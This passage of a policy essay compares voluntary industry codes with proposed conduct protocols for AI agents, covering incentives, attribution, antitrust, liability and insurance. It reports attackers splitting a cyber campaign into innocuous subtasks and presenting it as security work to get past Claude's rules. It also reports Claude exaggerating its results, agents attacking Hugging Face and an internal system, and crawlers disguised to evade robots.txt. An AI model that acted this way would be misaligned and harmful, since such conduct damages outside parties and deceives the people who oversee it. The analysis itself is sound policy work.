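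One study of a voluntary code followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the code. Releases at all plants in the sample fell by about 4% a year, so joining set plants back roughly four years. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because an earlier draft with fewer plants found no average effect on pollution per employee, and found increases of 7–9% in air pollution only under some assumptions. No version found that the code made the average member cleaner.

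The companion study *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found, surprisingly, that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. A different method, which matches members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even that would save about $180 million a year.

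The same code, which had no penalties, seems to have worked for accidents but failed for pollution. A likely explanation is that most of the harm from routine releases falls on the neighbours, while an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff. The company therefore has a reason to follow advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks. This explanation is inferred from two studies, which used somewhat different samples and methods.

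The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, cites an analysis that credits Responsible Care's success to executives who used industry meetings to put informal pressure on companies that lagged behind. That could explain the fall in accidents, but it is hard to reconcile with King and Lenox's pollution figures. The association also eventually lost faith in informal pressure. From 2005 it required every member to obtain certification from an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The pollution findings therefore apply to the older version of the code.

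### Nuclear power: inspectors from rival companies

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is the standard account of what followed. Its title describes how the utilities' leaders saw their position, since a disaster at one plant could ruin them all.

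Suppose that skipping a repair saves one utility 2 units of money but adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident. The accident would cost it 1,000 and each of 26 other utilities 500, because frightened voters would want their plants closed too. The first utility's expected loss is 1, so it gains by skipping the repair. The other utilities' expected losses add up to 13, so they have a good reason to send someone to check that the repair is done.

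Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, a consultant's article from about 2012, describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sent a team to each plant for two weeks every two years. The teams included experienced staff from other companies' plants, who could recognize a badly run control room. Each team wrote a report, and the plant's managers had to respond to it. At a closed session of INPO's yearly conference, the chief executives saw all the plants ranked from best to worst. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which INPO helped to write.

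The reports are confidential, and members avoid using them in lawsuits. This makes managers more willing to admit problems, but people who live near a plant can't read its grade.

The grade has financial consequences through insurance. The utilities belong to a collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and have instructed INPO to share their evaluations with the insurer. Ellis, INPO's chief executive, listed insurance rates, grades and industry pressure as ways to hold members accountable. INPO can also bypass a utility's chief executive and go to its board, and can suspend a member that still refuses to act. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that INPO had never needed to suspend a member, but that suspension would make it harder for a utility to get insurance and keep operating.

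Besides the insurer, INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. If INPO learns of a violation that the law requires a utility to report, it tells the utility first, and makes sure the NRC finds out if the utility doesn't report it. King and Lenox note that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They borrow Rees's description of the agency as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO rarely needs the NRC to step in, but managers who ignore INPO's inspectors know that it could.

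### How much credit INPO deserves

In the early 1980s a typical American reactor produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. INPO reports that workers' total radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels.

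Rees, who based his book on well over a hundred interviews, treats INPO as a powerful force behind the improvement. This is difficult to test because there were no non-members to compare with the members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the same reason for studying the chemical industry instead of industries where almost every company joins a code at once. Utilities also had other reasons to improve, since the NRC changed its rules after Three Mile Island and a reactor earns more money when it runs more of the time.

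*Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the campaign group Project on Government Oversight, disputes that the regulator was doing its part. It accuses the NRC of favouring the industry and of leaving some "high priority" safety issues open for nearly 20 years. INPO's inspections also have limits. In 2002 INPO had to warn its members about serious damage to the reactor vessel's lid at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that had been a member throughout. It traced the damage partly to a poor safety culture.

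Of these codes, INPO's still looks the most successful, but it had unusual advantages. King and Lenox point out that it involved fewer companies than Responsible Care and that regulation limited competition between them. In 2006 a manager from the utility Exelon spent a week helping a plant owned by a competitor, Entergy, with his bosses' full support.

INPO also doesn't lobby for nuclear power, because doing so could damage its credibility. In the oil industry, by contrast, a trade group, the American Petroleum Institute, wrote recommended safety practices. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, the institute spent years resisting a rule that would have required every offshore operator to have a full safety management system. The US government announced the rule only after the 2010 blowout, almost two decades after Britain had adopted a similar approach.

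### The web: requests that crawlers may ignore

A crawler is a program that collects web pages automatically. Since 1994, websites have been able to post a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages each crawler may fetch. The IETF's formal standard, published in 2022, states that the file doesn't control access, so the crawler's operator decides whether to honour the request. Bucknall and colleagues note that internet protocols generally succeed through soft power and the benefits of doing what everyone else does, and that builders remain free to depart from the specification.

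Search engines had good reason to comply because they needed websites' goodwill, and they sent the sites visitors in return. A crawler that gathers text to train a model, or to answer a question without sending the user to the site, offers the site much less.

For *Scrapers Selectively Respect Robots.txt Directives* (2025), researchers at Duke University changed the robots.txt instructions on their institution's sites and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. Bots complied less often as the instructions became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, reported that the share of AI bot requests that ignored robots.txt rose from about 3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit's business gives it a reason to overstate the problem, but a count like this can also miss crawlers that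 disguise themselves, so the true share may be higher.

In August 2025, Perplexity and Cloudflare, a company that protects a large share of the world's websites, had a dispute over disguised crawlers. Cloudflare set up new sites that no search engine had listed, used robots.txt to bar all bots, and then asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity gave detailed answers. Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, an undeclared one visited instead, posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. It estimated that the undeclared crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared one. In the same test, OpenAI's ChatGPT stopped crawling when robots.txt barred it.

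Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. It also argued that an assistant is not a crawler when it fetches a page because a user has just asked about it. Cloudflare took Perplexity off its list of verified bots and began to block the hidden traffic.

A website can usually find a breach in its own records and punish it by blocking the visitor, but only if it recognises the visitor. The two companies also disagreed about whom the rule covered. The drafters of robots.txt wrote it for crawlers, and an assistant that works for one person falls between a crawler and a reader. A conduct protocol would have the same problem if it applied to "agents" and a developer could call its product a browser.

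### AI developers' own pledges

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models before release and protecting them from theft. By the following summer, sixteen companies had signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. The average in that area was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

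A company that scored zero in this study had shown no public evidence of keeping its promise, but it may still have kept it. It may, for example, protect its model well and prefer not to disclose how. Outsiders can't tell such a company from one that does nothing, so the commitment has the same weakness as early Responsible Care. The study also didn't score companies that never signed, so it can't show whether signing changed anything.

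A company can also change a promise it made alone. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it removed that pledge from its safety policy and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new condition avoids the outcome in the restaurant game where a player keeps the rule, its rival breaks it, and the player gets 0. Anthropic made the change publicly, but a rival that had relied on the old pledge would have had no way to hold Anthropic to it.

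On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The auditor is an advance on the 2023 commitments, at least on paper. Its effect will depend on who reads the auditor's report and what they can do if it finds problems. INPO's inspectors would have had much less influence if their reports had gone only to each plant's own managers.

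### A voluntary code with a date for becoming law

In shipping, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) plans to make a voluntary code mandatory. The code, adopted in May 2026, covers cargo ships that sail by remote control or steer themselves. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out the timetable. The voluntary version took effect on 1 July 2026, and governments can now test it on real ships. The IMO plans to use the results of those trials to write the mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

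The code covers navigation, communications, fire safety and the centres from which people steer ships remotely. It also makes one person, the master, responsible for the ship at all times, even when ashore.

The fixed date gives shipowners a reason to follow the voluntary version now. Ships last for decades, so an owner who saves money on a non-compliant design may have to pay for a refit later. Early users will also have more influence over the final text, because the IMO will draw on their experience. But the deadline has slipped before, and owners may bet that it will slip again. No one can yet judge whether the code has changed how anyone builds or runs a ship.

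### When codes changed behaviour

| Code | Who sees a breach | Whom it hurts | Who can punish it | Members compared with outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before outside certification | Mainly the company itself | Neighbours, and the company too in an accident | The trade association, which had expelled nobody by 2000 | More pollution, fewer accidents |
| INPO | Inspectors from other utilities | Every utility | INPO, the insurer and the NRC | No outsiders, but large gains over time |
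| robots.txt | The website, if it recognises the crawler | The website | The website or its security provider, by blocking | No clear membership, and worse compliance with stricter requests |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Mainly the company itself | Mostly the public | Nobody formally | Signers averaged just over half, and nobody scored outsiders |
| White House accord, 2026 | An external auditor | Mostly the public | Nobody formally | Too new to judge |
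| Autonomous ship code | Governments that approve the ships | Crews, other ships and the owner | Governments, from 2032 | Too new to judge |

Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports Andrew King's view, based on this kind of evidence, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, clear and impartial checks, often by third parties, and a forum where members can change the rules. INPO is a good model because it meets all of these conditions, but for the same reason it is poor evidence about which of them mattered most. CUES, the Pacific naval code, has neither an outside inspector nor a regular review of breaches.

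The accident figures suggest that good advice may be enough when a breach mainly hurts the company that commits it. King's list leaves out this condition, which may be the easiest to satisfy. For agents, it would probably cover rules on avoiding collisions in a shared code repository, since both sides lose when their work breaks. Rules against hoarding reservations or planting hidden instructions are closer to the pollution case, because the agent's own user gains and someone else is harmed. Those rules need an inspector who can see the breach and a penalty that the member can't vote to remove.

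Penalties for breaking a code can come from outside the courts. For example, an insurer can raise its price, or a website can block a visitor. King and Lenox think an informed outsider should impose the penalties, partly because companies could use them against their rivals.

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required both members and non-members to report their pollution. No comparable public record exists for AI agents. SAFE, the proposed exchange for AI incidents, would collect reports from its own members, so researchers still couldn't compare them with non-members.

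## Where developers' incentives differ from those of navies

Voluntary codes have changed behaviour where a breach hurt the party that committed it, or where someone could see the breach and punish it. Both conditions held for the American and Soviet navies. Companies that build AI agents have weaker incentives of both kinds, and their customers can profit from a breach.

### A condition for keeping a rule

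A party that weighs only its own costs and benefits will keep a rule if

*g* ≤ *p* × *s* × *H* + *d* × *L*.

Here *g* is what the party gains by breaking the rule. The first part of the right-hand side is the harm it can expect to suffer itself, where *p* is the chance that the breach causes an incident, *H* is the total harm from an incident, and *s* is the share of that harm that falls on the party. The second part is the expected penalty, where *d* is the chance of attribution and *L* is what the party loses if others trace the breach to it, for example through fines, lost customers or retaliation.

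Suppose that *g* is 10, *p* is 1%, *H* is 1,000 and *L* is 20 for everyone. These numbers and those in the table are illustrative.

| | *s* | *d* | Expected cost of a breach | Keeps the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | 0.5 | 0.95 | 5 + 19 = 24 | Yes |
| Developer | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 | No |
| Developer, better attribution | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.5 + 12 = 12.5 | Yes |
| Developer, full liability | 1 | 0.2 | 10 + 4 = 14 | Yes |

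Attribution accounts for 15 points of the 19.5-point difference between the navy and the developer. Even the navy would break the rule if nobody could identify its ships, because its own share of the harm is only 5 points.

The last row is too optimistic because it assumes that the developer pays for every incident, including those that nobody traces to it. Liability also depends on attribution. If a court can make the developer pay only for the one incident in five that investigators trace, the expected cost drops from 14 to 6.4, and the developer breaks the rule. Investigators probably try harder after a serious incident than after a harmless breach. If they trace 60% of incidents, the expected cost is 10.2, which is just enough to make the developer follow the rule.

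### Who is harmed and who gains

A collision at sea damages both ships, whereas most of the harm from misbehaving agents falls on outsiders. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, lists several cases besides Hugging Face. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a registry of shared software, to temporarily stop accepting new users. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. Agents also targeted an Australian government website with health information, and reports describe attempts on the US Department of Commerce and more than 16,500 scans aimed at the United Nations.

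*When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, points out that harm can spread from a victim to its customers and suppliers, who may lose data or have to delay production. A developer that compensated just the company its agents broke into would still bear only a small share of the total harm.

Contracts can reduce that share further. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. In principle, this gives deployers a reason to choose better-behaved agents. But a travel company can't retrain the model it rents, and it may have no way to compare how rival models behave toward third parties.

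Developers can also make money from a breach. A captain who crowded a Soviet ship got a closer look at it, but he was not paid for what he saw. Developers sell agents partly on results, and a conduct protocol would forbid some of the methods that get results, such as the hidden commands in MIT's bargaining competition. The user gains first, and the developer shares in the gain if the user renews the subscription.

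Competition can also weaken developers' good intentions. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes how each laboratory may believe it is more careful than its rivals and conclude that it should continue development. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months, but no laboratory paused.

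That letter asked for much more than a conduct protocol would. A laboratory that pauses may lose its lead, while one whose agents don't lock others out of a server loses some deals and time. For most conduct rules, *g* is probably small enough that a moderate penalty could outweigh it.

### Orders, outsiders and speed

The admirals who negotiated the naval agreement also commanded the ships, but a developer that signs a conduct protocol doesn't give its agents their daily orders. Those come from deployers and users. Ben Hayum of CNAS says it is still unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against harm, or whether users share the responsibility for what they tell those models to do (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Lawyers and researchers at a panel in Washington thought a developer's liability would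 be harder to establish when a user deliberately directs an agent to do wrong (Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

A developer can train its model to refuse such orders, but this stops only users who have no easy alternative. Anyone who can run an open-weight model has one, and Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) worry about sophisticated attacks from such models running on private computers. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, APT28, a Russian state-backed group, has already attacked Ukrainian targets with a data-mining tool that drew on an open model through Hugging Face.

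Members also have more to lose by complying when there are outsiders. No developer loses customers by following the one-table rule if every shopping agent follows it. But if one popular agent ignores the rule, other developers' customers notice that its users get the best tables.

New entrants may also distrust a conduct protocol that the largest developers wrote among themselves. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that the rules for AI "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was criticising a plan to slow AI development, but he could object to such a protocol for the same reason.

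Speed makes each breach more dangerous. An agent working at the pace of those in Anthropic's queue experiment would make 18,000 requests in the ten minutes a manager might take to answer a message. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Palo Alto Networks that the fastest quarter of cyberattacks in 2025 extracted data four times as quickly as a year earlier.

In the worked example, doubling the expected harm would add 5 to a navy's loss from a breach but only 0.5 to a developer's. Faster agents would thus make a navy much more cautious but a developer only slightly more so. A fast agent may also finish before anyone could consult a commander, so the important decisions come before the encounter, when the developer trains the agent and the deployer sets its permissions.

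### What competition law lets rivals agree

Unlike navies, rival companies have to consider competition law when they agree on how their agents will behave. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge some agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Others, such as price-fixing and joint cuts in output, are illegal *per se*, which means that courts condemn them without examining the justification.

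The wording and form of an agreement can decide which antitrust test applies. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a joint promise to slow development with a joint promise to fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court could treat the first as a cut in output, while the second looks like ordinary cooperation.

Developers who publicly discuss coordinating with rivals can quickly face a lawsuit. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX endorsed the idea the same day. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that six days later, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an unlawful agreement to slow development. No court has yet ruled on whether such an agreement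 existed.

Felstead points out that commitments, notice to rivals, verification and consequences for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold, but would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were. If each laboratory decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but each has little assurance that the others will follow.

Safety may not be a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association defended its ethical ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the defence. If rival developers agreed that their agents would not haggle hard, or would not ask a competing hotel for a cheaper offer, their agreement would be close to the engineers' ban. Anthropic can adopt negotiating norms for its own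 agents with much less legal risk than by agreeing on them with OpenAI.

Price is the subject with the greatest antitrust risk. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) concludes from two American appeals court decisions that a pricing algorithm creates liability when it pools competitors' non-public information. One court revived claims that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room rates through shared software, while the other upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. In the European Union, authorities don't have to prove a formal agreement, because a concerted practice or an exchange of information can be enough.

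A protocol that requires agents to declare their orders must therefore leave out prices. If two hotels' agents told each other the lowest rate they would accept, they would pool the kind of information that got the casino hotels into trouble. The American test may also miss agents that collude through public prices alone, as Claude agents did in Anthropic's pricing game.

Companies can also break the law by agreeing to do too little. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to go beyond the legal requirements. A conduct protocol should therefore set a minimum that any member may exceed.

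Officials have left more room for safety cooperation than the lawsuit might suggest. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, saying that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, has offered to meet any leading laboratory with a concern. In 2014 the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies sharing technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise competition concerns. That statement should cover most of what developers share through an incident channel, provided that nobody adds prices or release dates.

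Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and didn't see the need for one, The Indian Express reports. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an exemption from competition law at the same time.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked competition experts about agreements between rivals to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance would be useful. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. The federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in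 December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

Competition law would probably allow most of the rules that the ferry company's and ticket seller's agents needed. Signing a note, pausing work on disputed files and refraining from hidden commands don't restrict what either company sells or charges. Joint punishment is harder to defend. Amazon can decide alone to block an agent, but if a group of shops agreed to block every agent outside the code, an excluded developer could accuse them of a boycott. The law is therefore more of an obstacle to raising *L* when members break the rules than to writing the rules.

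A company's lawyers may reject even a lawful agreement. Felstead notes that a company that loses a competition case can owe three times the damages, and that state attorneys general may sue even if the federal government does not.

### Why developers might do better than navies

A developer can change every copy of a hosted agent with one update. A navy can't change a whole fleet's conduct that quickly, because it has to train thousands of officers and then trust each of them in a crisis. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe an extreme example of such central control. The US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, which effectively disabled the models for every customer. The order was still in force when they wrote in July 2026. However, a bad update also reaches every copy, whereas two captains seldom make the same mistake at the same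 time.

A developer can also keep better records than a sailor with a camera. When an agent runs on the developer's computers, the company can log every instruction and action, which could in principle make attribution more reliable than the navy's 95% in the worked example. But *d* depends on what others can find out, and the developer holds the logs. Until outsiders have a right to see them or a trusted auditor checks them, the victim may still have to guess what happened.

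Developers are exposed to one another's agents too. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents attacked it, and those agents had already taken over one of OpenAI's own internal systems. This exposure raises *s*, the share of the harm that a developer bears itself, though perhaps not by enough. At 20% attribution, a developer in the worked example would have to bear 60% of the harm, more than the navy's share, before it kept the rule for that reason alone.

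Customers may help more. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has argued that laboratories have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because customers won't buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic. This argument is persuasive when an agent endangers its own user, for instance by deleting the wrong files, but less so when it cheats a stranger to get its user a cheaper room. Large companies have more reason to object to such cheating, because they need to keep their suppliers and protect their reputations. If cautious customers reduced the developer's gain from a breach from 10 to 4, the original expected cost of 4.5 would be enough to make it comply, without better attribution or new laws.

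Large developers with hosted models and business customers could match or beat the navies' record of following some rules. A small company that sells a low-priced agent to one-time customers is less likely to do so.

### State cyber services

A state's cyber service, which spies on or sabotages other countries' computers, has different reasons again.

| | Navies | Developers | Cyber services |
|---|---|---|---|
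| Gain from a breach | A closer look, or pressure on a rival | Better results for users, and more sales | Often the purpose of the mission |
| Who bears the harm | Both crews | Mostly outsiders | The target, and sometimes bystanders |
| Attribution | Flags, hull numbers and cameras | Good if the agent signs or others can see the logs | Poor, because the agent is meant to hide |
| Loss after attribution | A complaint, or similar treatment in return | Customers, lawsuits and blocked access | A ruined operation and possible retaliation |
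| Who can change behaviour | Commanders, through orders and training | The developer, through an update | The service, in secret |

The best-known case is a campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and assessed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies.

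*From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by the security company Irregular, explains how the operation worked. Irregular also ran some of the tests behind the 2026 break-ins. People chose the objectives, and software around Claude split the work into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password. Each task looked like something a company's own security staff might do. The attackers also misrepresented the operation to Claude as legitimate security work. Anthropic estimated that the agents did 80–90% of the work.

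Claude also exaggerated its results, claiming access it did not have and presenting public information as a discovery. People had to check its findings, which slowed the campaign. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that the operation's impact is unknown. The 80–90% figure is one company's estimate from its own records, and it is better evidence of how much work the attackers delegated than of how much damage they did.

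A conduct protocol would have done almost nothing to stop GTG-1002, because the attackers would have had reason to evade it. A signed declaration would have ended the operation before it began, and an agent that paused to contact the target's staff would have been useless to them. Claude already had rules against such work, and the attackers bypassed them.

Anthropic, an American company, could see the campaign because the group used a model on Anthropic's service. Irregular warns that attackers could spread the work across several providers so that none sees more than a fragment. Attackers who ran an open-weight model on their own computers would leave no record with any provider. Either method may make the next campaign harder to attribute.

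Suppose a secret operation is worth 50 to the service, *s* is 0.02 and *d* is 0.2, with the other numbers as before. The expected loss from breaking a general conduct rule is 0.2 + 4 = 4.2. Even if attribution were certain, the loss would be 20.2, still far below the gain of 50.

Some governments are also openly interested in autonomous agents. In its cyber strategy of March 2026, quoted in Kraprayoon and Ee's *When AI runs the operations*, the US government promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for both network defence and disruption. An August article in Just Security suggests that a new US programme may let private companies run AI cyber operations for the government. If a developer took such work, a foreign rival would have to ask which of the developer's agents the conduct protocol covered, and would have little reason to believe the developer's answer.

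In Foreign Affairs (2026), Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon argue that autonomous agents may weaken a trade-off that used to restrain even aggressive states. They imagine agents that spread through critical sectors, lie dormant for long periods, and then delete enough data to halt much of an economy. As the agents become more reliable, operators will be tempted to give them more independence. IAPS's *In Foreign Affairs* summarises their remedies as stronger technical defences, restored institutional capacity and new international norms. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) also argues that such weapons are a credible path to catastrophe.

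A norm that restricts targets has a better chance than one that governs how agents behave. States are unlikely to give up spying, but they might agree not to let agents act on their own inside power grids or hospitals. A mistake there can start a war, and an agent that adapts without orders may spread to networks its own side depends on. Suppose such an operation is also worth 50, but *p* is 5%, *H* is 5,000 and *s* is 0.2. The state's own expected harm is then 50, equal to the operation's value, so even a small chance of a penalty gives it reason to hold back. This works only if the government judges the danger correctly, and a service that overrates its control over its agents will set *p* too low.

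Defenders can also raise *d* without the attacker's cooperation. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose decoy computers that attract autonomous attackers and record how they behave, and an international exchange where AI companies and cloud providers would share warnings. They also want operators of critical infrastructure to use agent identifiers. A spy's agent won't carry a genuine one, but a power company that knows which agents belong on its network can examine the rest more closely. With these measures, defenders would probably detect an agent before they could tell which government sent it.

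### Liability

In the United States, liability has more political support than other ways of influencing developers. According to Eastland, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. On 9 October 2026, the government's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and threatened unspecified consequences for delay.

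Existing law may not be strong enough for this. A person who sues for negligence generally has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and caused a recognised injury as a result. The hotel whose guest's agent booked twenty rooms could show an injury, but it might struggle to show that a laboratory it had never dealt with owed it a duty of care. Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, which is hard to find when nobody at the company knew what the agent was doing.

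On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that could expose both builders and operators of agents to civil and criminal liability when those agents hack something. This would raise *s* in the cases that have alarmed people most. It would do less about ordinary bad conduct, because a diner who can't get a table won't hire a lawyer, and thousands of such small losses can add up without a lawsuit.

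Making both the developer and the deployer liable seems better than choosing one, because the developer can correct the model and the deployer decides what access it gets. A victim could also pursue one if the other had no money.

### Insurance

Insurance can undo the effect of liability if an insurer covers all the harm for a fixed premium, because the developer's share of the cost of any new incident then falls back towards zero. To prevent this, the insurer has to tie the premium to the developer's conduct, as the nuclear utilities' collective insurer can with INPO's grades. In the worked example, a discount of 6 for developers that follow the protocol and let the insurer check their logs would be enough, because it raises the cost of a breach from 4.5 to 10.5.

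Insurers don't seem ready to price conduct this finely. Spider's Web's *Nadchodzi czas zapłaty. Tworzyli maszynę-boga, teraz panicznie szukają polis* (2026), a Polish report that draws on the *Financial Times*, describes the broker Aon's review of more than 300 AI-related court cases, which found that the losses could fall under many kinds of policy, including those for financial crime, intellectual property and technology errors. Insurers also have to decide whether thousands of actions by a swarm count as one event or many, which can determine how much a policy pays.

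According to Stewarts, a victim's ordinary cyber policy may well cover an attack by an agent, since such policies usually cover unauthorised access regardless of who or what was responsible. The operator's cover is much less certain, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI from general liability policies. An exclusion leaves a rich company with the full cost, which should make it careful, but a small company might fail and leave its victims unpaid.

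Many insurance policies also exclude state-sponsored attacks. This gives a victim's insurer a financial reason to blame a foreign government, which is unhelpful when that government and the victim's are trying to find out whether an incident was an accident.

Mandatory insurance would deal with companies that can't pay. The Washington panel discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on compensation for nuclear accidents. Nuclear insurers had a few fixed plants to assess, but an AI insurer would have to assess agents that can change with every update.

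### Access, procurement and statute

Shops, repositories and developers can make good conduct a condition of access, which raises *L* without needing a court. If attribution stays at 20%, losing access would have to cost the developer at least 47.5 to make it comply, more than twice the original penalty. Smaller increases in both attribution and loss can also be enough, because the two are multiplied. With attribution at 40% and a loss of 30, the expected cost is 12.5.

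Developers can also withhold a model from deployers who misuse it. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and in June expanded access to another 150 organisations in fifteen countries. The risk of losing access gives these organisations a reason not to misuse the model, but the threat weakens as rivals and open-weight developers offer models that are nearly as good.

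Governments are among the largest buyers, and they can use their contracts to require conduct rules or to press developers to abandon them. In February 2026, the US secretary of defense demanded unrestricted military access to Claude and threatened to end Anthropic's $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous lethal targeting or domestic mass surveillance. The Department of Defense then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI received a military contract within hours of the ban. A developer that promises its rivals restraint could face the same pressure from a customer it can't easily replace.

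A statute could change several terms at once. It could raise *d* by requiring developers to keep logs and let auditors read them, and set penalties that members of a club would hesitate to impose on one another. It would also bind new entrants. Felstead adds that a legal duty would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. He doesn't expect Congress to pass a mandatory pause soon. A narrower law on identification and records would restrict products much less and might meet less resistance, but even its passage is uncertain because the administration prefers to rely on existing liability law.

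National law also has limited reach abroad. An American statute could set conditions for Chinese agents that visit American websites, but it could not easily govern an encounter between a Chinese agent and an American one on a server in Brazil. Congress would probably exempt American cyber services from any such law, as other legislatures would exempt their own.
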